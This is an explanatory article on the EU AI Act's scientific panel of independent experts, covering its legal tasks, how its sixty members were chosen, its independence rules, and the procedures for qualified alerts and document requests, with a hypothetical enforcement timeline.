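# The EU AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts on general-purpose AI

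## What the panel is and what the AI Act asks of it

The scientific panel of independent experts consists of 60 specialists who advise the European Commission and national authorities on enforcing the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of their work concerns general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can warn the Commission about models and help it evaluate them, but they cannot fine a company, give it orders or ban its product.

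The panel's legal basis is *Article 68* of the Act, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission chooses the experts and appointed the first 60 on 1 June 2026. They must be independent of every company that supplies AI and may not take instructions from anyone. The panel is separate from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to assess the science for governments worldwide. The UN panel has no role under EU law.

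### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The definition that accompanies artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* describes a general-purpose AI model as one with significant generality, meaning that it performs many distinct tasks competently and developers can build it into many different products, regardless of how the company releases it. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release to the market. The Act also distinguishes between a model and an AI system that runs on it, such as a recruitment tool built on a large language model, and different authorities may be responsible for the two.

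The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and then puts it on the market under its own name. A laboratory that gives its model away is also a provider.

Systemic risk has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. A defect in a model used in thousands of products might therefore be a systemic risk, but a defect in one firm's hiring software is not, even if it seriously harms applicants.

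Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to be classified as carrying systemic risk. The first, according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, is to have "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to establish with technical tools such as benchmarks. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

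The second way is for the Commission to decide that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, whatever its compute. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel, and it weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), these include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the number of registered users. A fairly small model could qualify this way if it turned out to be unusually good at attacking computer networks.

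A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it has, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. It can contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, summarises the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which require that argument to rest on the model's capabilities. If the argument fails, the provider takes on extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack.

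The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, unchanged since the Act became law despite pressure to revise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief governments that September on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own firms, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now a member of the panel, was among the experts who favoured a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, Bertuzzi (2026) found, and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Commission can change the figure without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can only block. As more models pass the threshold, it becomes less useful for identifying the dangerous ones, and the Commission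 will depend more on people who can assess capabilities directly.

### Who advises, who represents states and who decides

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, makes the decisions. It has no separate legal existence, so references to it in the Act mean the Commission. The panel therefore advises a Commission department rather than an independent European AI regulator. The department is small for the job, which partly explains why the Commission wants outside experts. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the department's evaluation unit at 36.

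The AI Board represents the member states and coordinates how they apply the Act. *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (European Commission, 2026) reports that in November 2026 governments compared their experience of appointing market surveillance authorities and dealing with prohibited uses of AI. They also endorsed new rules under which the Board will elect its chair for two years. The Board does not direct the panel, but the Commission must consult the Board on how many experts to appoint, and the AI Office must inform the Board before acting on one of the panel's alerts.

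The Advisory Forum is the body for interested parties. It has 174 members, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology consultancy's site that credits the figure to the Commission. The Commission appointed the Forum and the panel on the same day and set out their remits in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Forum advises on the whole Act, including technical standards, and draws its members from industry, civil society and academia, with permanent places for bodies such as the EU's cybersecurity agency. The panel has a narrower remit and stricter entry conditions. One of the Forum's two co-chairs is the chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese firm that supplies AI-based analytics (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). Somebody in that job could hardly sit on the panel, because its rules exclude employees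 of AI providers.

### The tasks in Article 68(3)

Article 68(3) lists eight tasks for the panel. Five concern general-purpose models and the systems built on them, and the other three concern policing AI on national markets.

The panel's best-known task is to alert the AI Office to possible systemic risks at Union level. Suppose several members find that a newly released model can break into company networks with little human help. Its training compute was below 10^25 floating-point operations, so the provider may not have notified anyone. A majority of the panel could then send a qualified alert, a formal and reasoned warning under Article 90. The Commission could respond by demanding documents, evaluating the model or designating it as a model with systemic risk.

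The panel also contributes to tools and methods for evaluating what models can do, including benchmarks. One example would be a test of how much a model helps an amateur through the steps of making a biological weapon. This work has only just begun. In November 2026, members discussed what their first projects on evaluations, cyber risk and biological risk should cover, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

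Two of the panel's eight tasks are to advise on classification. One concerns which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. If a provider's model crosses the compute threshold and the provider submits test results to show that the model is harmless, the AI Office could ask the panel whether the results support that conclusion. The other task is broader and covers the classification of various general-purpose models and systems. For example, a company might use a great deal of compute to train a model that only transcribes speech, and the AI Office would have to decide whether a model with one skill is general-purpose.

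The last of the five tasks is to help develop "tools and templates", which Article 68 does not define. These could include a standard form for providers to report serious incidents. In a looser sense, they could also include the questions that the panel contributed in autumn 2026 to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned incidents of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

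The remaining tasks bring in the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether AI systems on their markets comply with the Act. Such an authority can ask for the panel's support. It might be examining a tutoring app that gives children dangerous advice, for instance, and have nobody on its staff able to test the model underneath. Article 14 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the instrument that governs how the panel works, contains the procedure:

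1. The authority sends its request through the AI Office, stating the purpose and showing why the help is necessary and proportionate.
2. The AI Office weighs the request against the panel's available capacity and the need to give every member state access to experts. It has two weeks from receipt of the complete request, and the request is not complete while the AI Office is waiting for further information.
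3. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur, the panel member who leads the task, and two contributors. If it refuses, it must give the authority its reasons.

National authorities must therefore go through the AI Office, which controls access to the experts. If general-purpose models require a lot of work in a given year, there could be little capacity left to help anyone else.

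The panel also supports cross-border market surveillance. Under Article 74(11), national authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk AI systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. If the same credit-scoring product appeared to discriminate in both Spain and Poland, the panel could help the two authorities test it in the same way. There may be little of this work for a while, because the main obligations for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

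The eighth task is to support the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure of Article 81, which deals with disagreements between countries. For example, if the French authority withdrew an exam-marking system from its market and the Danish authority objected that the system was sound, the Commission would decide whether the French measure was justified. If it was, the other member states would have to act against the system too; if not, France would have to lift its measure. Such a dispute could easily depend on a technical question, such as whether the system marks some groups of pupils down, which the experts would help answer.

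Under Article 7(2) of the Implementing Regulation, panel members may decide at any time to prepare qualified alerts "or other tasks" on their own initiative. In practice this freedom must apply mainly to the five tasks on general-purpose models, because the panel supports a market surveillance authority only at that authority's request and cannot itself begin a joint investigation or a safeguard procedure. Members who prepare an alert unprompted also receive no fee, since the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

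### Legal dates and the limits of the panel's role

Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation on 7 March 2025. The rules on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as did Article 68, but the panel had no members for another ten months. The Commission's powers to enforce those rules against providers took effect on 2 August 2026, two months after the appointments.

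The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its availability and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Only the Commission has these powers. The panel cannot even require a provider to hand over a document; it has to ask the Commission to do so. When the panel issues an alert, the AI Office decides whether to take any measures and closes the alert if it decides against them. Individual members can get closer to enforcement than the panel as a body, because the Commission may appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission must check whether the appointment would compromise any task they already have on the panel.

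The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, changed almost none of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not amend Articles 51, 68 or 90. Its only direct change for the panel is to Article 69(2), on fees. A member state that calls on the experts may have to pay for them, and the rate is now the same as the Commission's.

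The indirect effects could be larger. The amendments widen the AI Office's exclusive supervision of AI systems. It now covers most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office that the panel advises therefore supervises more of the market. But the office may also appoint other independent experts and auditors for this supervision, so the panel won't necessarily take on the extra work.

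## How the sixty members were chosen and how their independence is checked

The European Commission opened applications for the panel on 16 June 2025 and closed them on 14 September. Its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) set the number of places at 60, the most that the Implementing Regulation allows. Applicants needed a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, and a record of scientific impact in research on AI or its effects. They submitted a CV, a statement of up to two pages about what they could contribute, and a declaration of interests.

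They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas:

- evaluating what models can do, tend to do and bring about, for example through benchmarks or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- methods of risk assessment, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use
- technical ways of reducing risk, such as filters, safety training and watermarks, and the company policies that go with them
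- risks from misuse and deployment, which range from biological weapons to mass manipulation and discrimination
- the use of models for cyberattacks
- providers' own security, including the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model)
- emergent risks, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or improve their own successors
- measuring training compute and verifying the figures that providers report

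All eight areas concern general-purpose models. The Implementing Regulation also mentions expertise in applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, but the European Commission wanted this first panel to help enforce the rules on general-purpose AI, which were about to take effect. So the panel is probably better prepared to judge a test for bioweapons risk than to help a national authority examine a credit-scoring product, although it may have to do both.

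More than 1,000 people applied for the sixty places, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), so fewer than 6% were chosen. One of them was Judith Simon, a professor at the university. The members were appointed on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after the application deadline.

Members serve for 24 months, until mid-2028, and the Commission can renew their terms. Applicants who met the criteria but were not appointed go onto a reserve list, which stays valid for the same two years. If a member leaves early, the Commission can pick a replacement from the list instead of running another call. This could save a lot of time, since the first call took almost a year from opening to appointment.

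### The nationality rules

Under Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation, the panel should include at least one and at most three nationals of each EU member state and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which take part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). The minimum applies only if a suitable candidate has applied and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs. Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of the 60 members. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender is underrepresented.

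The table below rearranges the European Commission's list of members by nationality. The last eight countries on the right are outside the EEA.

| Nationality | Members | Nationality | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Matthias Samwald, Charlotte Stix | Malta | Jean Gové |
| Belgium | Maarten Herbosch, Nicolas Moës, Karl Tuyls | Netherlands | Maarten de Rijke, Nandi Schoots |
| Bulgaria | Veselka Boeva | Norway | Julia Mykhailiuk |
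| Croatia | Daniel Paleka | Poland | Sebastian Cygert, Jakub Growiec, Katarzyna Wac |
| Cyprus | Charalambos Menelaou | Portugal | Claudio Mayrink Verdun |
| Czechia | Jana Nowaková, Ivan Zelinka | Romania | Roxana Radu, Bianca Vieru |
| Denmark | Dan Saattrup Smart | Slovakia | Ivana Budinská |
| Estonia | Janika Leoste | Slovenia | Emilija Stojmenova Duh |
| Finland | Merja Mattila, Anna Katariina Wisakanto | Spain | Javier Del Ser, Asunción Gómez-Pérez, José Hernández-Orallo |
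| France | Céline Castets-Renard, Raja Chatila, Tom David | Sweden | Markus Anderljung, Fredrik Heintz, Hjalmar Wijk |
| Germany | Mario Fritz, Marius Hobbhahn, Judith Simon | Australia | Cassidy Nelson |
| Greece | Haralambos Mouratidis | Canada | Yoshua Bengio, Jassi Pannu |
| Hungary | Alexandra Abbas | China | Zhijing Jin |
| Iceland | Halldóra Mogensen | Egypt | Sahar Abdelnabi |
| Ireland | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Switzerland | Vincent Lenders |
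| Italy | Alessandro Abate, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Walter Quattrociocchi | Ukraine | Maksym Andriushchenko |
| Latvia | Anastasija Nikiforova | United Kingdom | Adam Gleave, Jacob Hilton |
| Lithuania | Kamilė Lukošiūtė, Mantas Mazeika | United States | Miles Brundage, Michael Chen |
| Luxembourg | Michèle Finck | | |

The list satisfies the rules. It contains 49 EEA nationals (47 from the EU, one Icelander and one Norwegian) and 11 people from elsewhere. Every member state has at least one national on the panel, and seven have the maximum of three. Liechtenstein has none, which is allowed if nobody suitable applied. Lenders counts as a non-EEA national because Switzerland belongs to the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) but not to the EEA. The European Commission's notice of the call blurred this point by stating the 80% rule in terms of EU and EFTA countries. The panel has only one more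 EEA national than the rule requires, so if two left, the Commission could replace only one of them with somebody from outside the area.

The rules consider members' nationality, not where they work. Mouratidis, the only Greek member, directs a data science institute in England, according to the University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Mazeika, a Lithuanian, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that announced his appointment (CAIS, 2026). Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Jin all have posts at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, but take up three of the 12 places open to outsiders. The balance of nationalities may therefore be a poor guide to which countries' regulators and research communities the members know well.

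### Who the members are

Most members are academics. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, and work at universities and institutes from Linköping to the Basque Country (ELLIS, 2026). The University of Cambridge lists five panel members with ties to its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an unusually large number for one centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo are at the centre, and Stix and Wisakanto are former members.

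A smaller group comes from research organisations that test advanced models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, where Stix has also worked. Wijk and Chen have worked at METR, and Gleave co-founded FAR.AI. All three organisations are outside the companies that build the models.

Four members helped lead the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Bengio and Samwald chaired working groups, and Anderljung and Castets-Renard were vice-chairs. They know the intent behind each commitment, which should help the AI Office, but they may find it harder than others would to conclude that a measure they wrote does not work.

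Both of the panel's leaders are policy researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the chair, directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a Cambridge programme on the risks and governance of advanced AI. He works on foresight and leads several projects on cooperation with researchers in China, according to *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI. He previously ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and helped set up the Leverhulme Centre, according to AI: Futures and Responsibility's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ph.D*.

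Moës, the vice-chair, is an economist who heads The Future Society, a think tank. The Foresight Institute's *Nick Moës* describes him as active in drafting the AI Act and building its enforcement mechanisms. He also represented Belgium until 2024 on the international and European committees that write technical standards for AI. He therefore knows the enforcement system in detail, but he also helped design it.

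Under Article 5 of the Implementing Regulation, the members recommend a chair and vice-chair from among themselves by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. Both serve for the panel's term and can be renewed once, whereas the regulation does not limit how often ordinary members can serve. The members' vote gives the chair and vice-chair some standing of their own, but the Commission, which the panel advises, makes the final decision.

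### The objection to national quotas

While the Commission was still choosing members, Zenner (2025) argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the nationality rules would weaken the panel. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and worked on the AI Act negotiations, but he wrote in a personal capacity. The Implementing Regulation needed the approval of national governments, and Zenner says they used this leverage to press for quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models, and urged the Commission to use the exception for countries without a suitable candidate.

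Zenner wrote that earlier EU expert groups had relied, with mixed results, on generalists who were involved in public debate but did not work closely with the technology. For the panel, he wanted specialists who had experience uncovering models' capabilities and risks from outside the companies. He also wanted people in their 20s and 30s who would do the work, and warned against a panel of retirees. He cited the Code of Practice as evidence and credited its success largely to vice-chairs who had practical expertise and worked long hours.

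He largely got what he asked for on evaluators. The quotas do not seem to have kept evaluators out, since Hobbhahn, Stix and Wijk are EU nationals. Two of the Code's vice-chairs are also on the panel. The result on age is harder to judge because the Commission's list gives no ages. The panel includes early-career researchers as well as long-established professors such as Chatila and Bengio.

The quotas probably had a modest effect. Reserving one place for each of the 29 countries on the list left the Commission 31 places to fill without regard to any national minimum. The minimum could have changed the outcome mainly in the 16 countries with a single member. Ireland is one of them, and its member is the chair. Zenner's worry fits Iceland and Slovenia better. Iceland's member, Mogensen, is a former member of its parliament, and Slovenia's, Stojmenova Duh, is an electrical engineer who was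 minister for digital transformation. Both may be good advisers on how AI affects society, but neither is known for testing advanced models.

Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three members, the maximum. A fourth German evaluator might have been more useful than someone who was chosen, but the list doesn't show who was left out. The Commission filled only 11 of the 12 places open to outsiders, so that limit did not keep anyone out.

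### The independence rule

The Act requires the experts to be independent. Article 10(2) of the Implementing Regulation specifies that, during the term, an expert may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

That last clause is ambiguous. It could explain why the regulation forbids employment and contracts, or it could narrow the ban, so that a member may have a contract with a provider if the contract is too trivial to influence anybody. The call contains the same ban without the clause, and starts it at the moment of application.

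A literal reading of the call's version would exclude nearly everyone. A researcher who pays for a ChatGPT subscription has a contract with OpenAI, and a professor whose university releases its own model may be an employee of a provider. The narrower reading is therefore more workable, but it requires the secretariat to decide which contracts matter. The secretariat consists of staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and no body outside the Commission checks their judgement.

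An earlier draft was stricter. The Commission published it on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. The draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider, as quoted in the *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). It also listed the absence of any conflict of interest among the selection criteria, yet required the chair and secretariat to consider members' possible conflicts when assigning tasks. The ICCL noticed that this was contradictory, since members chosen for having no conflicts would have none to consider. It wanted to resolve this by making any conflict a bar to membership.

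The Commission instead dropped the ban on financial interests and the criterion about conflicts from the final regulation, but kept the instruction to consider conflicts when assigning tasks. A member can now own shares in an AI company unless the secretariat regards them as a disqualifying conflict. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) lists conflicts of interest among the matters on which the text changed significantly.

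### What members have to declare

Much therefore depends on the declaration of interests. On the form attached to the call, applicants must disclose any job, consultancy or unpaid post in the past five years with an organisation that has an interest in the panel's field. The same applies to seats on managing or advisory boards, research funding and expert testimony. Applicants must also list relevant patents, close relatives' interests, and current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company or with at least 5% of its votes. Somebody with €9,000 in each of five AI companies could leave the investment question blank, although a final question covers anything else that might appear to compromise their independence.

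A "yes" does not by itself disqualify an applicant. Commission staff study the answers, check public information such as publications, and decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as barring them from drafting an opinion or from a vote. Members must update the form whenever their circumstances change.

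The European Commission publishes the members' declarations and biographies in one document, so anyone can look up a particular member, for example to check past employment. Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024, well within the five years that the declaration form covers. The ban on employment does not reach back that far, and the Commission evidently values such backgrounds, since it mentioned industry experience when it announced the panel.

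### Members whose organisations test models for developers

Independence is hardest to judge for experts who work for evaluators. Apollo Research and METR have both tested OpenAI's models before release, and such work depends on access that a developer can withdraw. Article 10(2) refers only to the expert's own employment and contracts, so the ban does not clearly apply if a developer has an agreement with the expert's employer. The declaration form is broader and requires applicants to report support that their research organisation has received, including support in kind, such as free computing credits. A paid testing contract is less clearly covered by that question, but the final question should cover it.

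Before the Commission had written any rules, the ICCL urged it to keep experts with conflicts of interest off the panel. In a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to gain indirect influence over regulators. They thought the Commission could not manage conflicts in such a field and had to eliminate them, if necessary by moving conflicted experts to the Advisory Forum. They also argued that an AI provider could challenge a decision against it on impartiality grounds, as the drug company D&A Pharma had in a case it won at the EU's Court of Justice in March 2024.

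The legal risk is real, but the Act does not require eliminating conflicts of interest. As artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, Article 68(4) requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts, which implies that some will arise. The letter also weakens its assurance that good neutral experts would be easy to find by quoting an American official who said that truly neutral academics were becoming rare.

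Zenner took the opposite view. He argued that the best people in the field often have research grants, red teaming contracts or policy work with companies, and that this is tolerable if enough members have no such ties and the group as a whole is impartial. A good practical reason to agree is that people who have tested unreleased models know how a developer's results can mislead, and a panel without them would have to rely more on what developers report. But Article 10(2) appears to forbid a member from having a current red teaming contract with a provider, so his argument applies better to past contracts.

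The AI Office has been working on a standard for outside evaluators who assess models on behalf of providers. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, evaluators should be free from a provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office plans to score them on independence as well as skill. These requirements don't apply to panel members, but it would be odd if an organisation scored too low to assess a company's model while one of its staff advised the Commission on the same model.

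Evaluators may also benefit from strict regulation, because their organisations get more work when the AI Office expects more outside testing. They should probably not advise on who qualifies as an evaluator, even when no developer is involved.

The panel has 60 members, so a few can be excluded from a particular task without much difficulty. The Commission could assign work such as the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic to members without ties to either company. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it does, because Article 12 of the Implementing Regulation requires the secretariat to publish members' declarations but not the restrictions it imposes based on them.

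## How to issue a qualified alert and obtain information from a provider

The panel has two formal procedures for acting on a particular model. It can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which takes 31 of its 60 votes, or ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, which takes 20. An alert is still easier to start because members can begin one without permission, whereas a request for documents needs a rapporteur, whom members cannot appoint themselves.

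### The grounds for an alert

Article 90 of the AI Act lets the panel send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Article 51 conditions for systemic risk. A model of any size could justify an alert on the first ground if it gave strangers working instructions for attacking power grids. The panel could send an alert on the second ground if a provider trained a model above the compute threshold without telling anyone, even if the model seemed harmless.

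"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. Members don't have to prove that the model has caused harm or that the provider has broken a rule. But a general worry that models are getting better at deception would probably not be concrete enough. Members would have to name a model and describe what could go wrong.

The alert must give a point of contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. Members can add anything else they consider relevant, including information they have gathered themselves. They can therefore base an alert entirely on published research and their own experiments.

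### The vote

Under Article 18 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, whether or not they all vote. On a full panel that means 31 votes in favour, so a vote of 30 to 2 would fail.

Recital 10 of the regulation justifies requiring a majority by citing an alert's possible implications for the provider. The provider has no right to be heard before the panel votes, and an alert could damage its reputation if it leaked. The majority rule makes it hard for a few members with a grudge or a pet theory to trigger an investigation. It also requires an expert on biological weapons who has found something alarming to persuade at least 30 colleagues, many of whom work in other fields.

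### What the AI Office does with an alert

The panel sends the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. The panel can use the same interface to correct, change or withdraw the alert.

The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a "complete" alert to decide whether to launch any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. It may ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives. The regulation does not limit how many times the AI Office can ask. The AI Office might often need more time because its evaluation unit is small.

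If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. After consulting the panel's chair, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measures. If the AI Office decides against any measures, it closes the alert.

Article 19 does not require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert, which is the panel's most serious kind of warning. This is odd, because the AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents or a national authority's request for help. It must also report regularly to the Board on requests for documents, but it has no similar duty for closed alerts.

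Article 90 provides that the European Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but does not require it to. Recital 163 states that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals are not binding. The panel can send a second alert with better evidence.

### The measures that can follow

The mildest measure is a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which could settle simple questions without a formal demand. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can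 fine a provider solely for failing to supply information properly.

The AI Office can also evaluate the model after consulting the Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the provider's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies with the Act, or when the AI Office wants to investigate the systemic risks of a model that carries them. The article lists alerts about a concrete risk as a reason for such an investigation.

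*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how much access evaluators can get. The Commission can demand the source code, the model weights and access to the servers that run the model, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. Where necessary, the Commission can also require the provider to switch off its logging so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

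Article 93 gives the European Commission its strongest powers. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its obligations, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. If the provider offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

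This sequence could be too slow in an emergency. The 2026 regulation therefore allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has infringed the Act, so the Commission might not be able to order these measures for a dangerous model whose provider has followed all the rules.

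### How an alert can lead to designation

The Commission may also respond to an alert by designating the model as one with systemic risk, whatever its training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Article 52 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, not alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, although the latter seem the most natural reason to designate a model. Recital 113 of the Act, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page, supports reading Article 52 to cover both, because it describes alerts as a way to make the AI Office aware of models that may need classification. The omission is probably a drafting error, and it matters little because the Commission can designate a model without any alert. Members who want a designation could still avoid an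 argument by citing both grounds, if the evidence supports both.

The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks only if the model is already classified as carrying them. For a smaller model, the Commission would therefore need to designate it as a systemic-risk model first, or the AI Office would have to evaluate it for compliance instead.

Designation is not one of the measures in Articles 91 to 93, so on a literal reading of Article 19, the AI Office would have to close an alert if designation was the only response it wanted. A closed alert therefore doesn't necessarily mean the AI Office thought the panel was wrong.

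### How the panel can request a provider's documents

Articles 15 to 17 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation set out the procedure for obtaining information that the panel needs for its own work:

1. The Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors for a task, after consulting the chair.
2. At least one third of the panel's members, or 20 of 60, authorise the rapporteur to make a request.
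3. The rapporteur sends the request to the AI Office, with the names of the three members and the purpose. It must show that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from carrying out the task, and that the request covers no more information than the task requires.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving the complete request. It may ask for more information first, as it can with an alert. If it refuses, it must tell the panel why.
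5. If it agrees, the Commission sends the provider a formal request with a deadline.
6. The rapporteur declares that the members will use the information only for the stated purpose and describes how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office then gives the rapporteur and contributors access for a limited time, which it can extend.

The test in step 3 is strict. If a rapporteur could write an opinion without the documents, though a weaker one, the AI Office could argue that a refusal would not prevent the work. Even if the Office finds the request necessary and proportionate, under the regulation it "may" prepare the demand to the provider but does not have to.

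The AI Office can also refuse the panel access at the last step if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. The provider may already have handed over the documents by then, so the Commission could hold information that the panel requested but cannot read.

According to Recital 12, these limits are needed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. That is a good reason to restrict access, because a provider's internal security tests might be useful to its competitors and to anyone who wants to misuse the model. Keeping such documents safe would be much harder with sixty people at dozens of institutions than with three.

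The restriction creates a problem when members need the documents to decide on an alert. Only three members can read them, but 31 must vote in favour, so at least 28 of those votes must come from members who have not seen the documents and have to rely on whatever the rapporteur is allowed to tell them.

The Act appears to contain another mistake here. Article 91 allows such requests for the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but in the text on Mishcon de Reya's website, Article 68(2) contains the criteria for choosing experts and Article 68(3) contains the tasks. The Implementing Regulation refers to the correct paragraph. A provider might try to use the error to resist a request, but a court would probably read the reference as Article 68(3).

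Members can also suggest questions for the AI Office's own requests for information. According to the European Commission, they did so for requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026. Suggesting questions is much simpler, but Article 17 gives members access only to information that the Commission obtained through the panel's own procedure.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company called Fennick releases a model, Fennick-4, that turns out to be unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Some panel members want to see Fennick's internal tests before the panel votes on an alert.

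| Date in 2027 | What happens | Vote or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Fennick releases the model, which it trained with 6 × 10^24 operations | Compute is below the threshold |
| 8 February | Four panel members find that the model can break into copies of hospital networks, and start work on an alert | No vote needed |
| 15 February | At their request, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors | The regulation sets no deadline |
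| 22 February | The panel authorises a request for Fennick's security tests, and the rapporteur submits it | 23 members in favour, 20 needed |
| 1 March | The AI Office asks why the rapporteur needs the full test logs | The request is now incomplete |
| 8 March | The rapporteur drops the logs and asks only for the test reports | Decision due by 22 March |
| 19 March | The AI Office agrees, and the Commission sends Fennick the request | Fennick must answer by 9 April |
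| 12 April | The rapporteur signs the declaration, and the three members get access | The AI Office allows four weeks |
| 3 May | The panel votes for an alert and sends it | 34 for, 9 against, 17 not voting; 31 needed |
| 10 May | The AI Office asks whether anyone has repeated the members' experiments | The alert is now incomplete |
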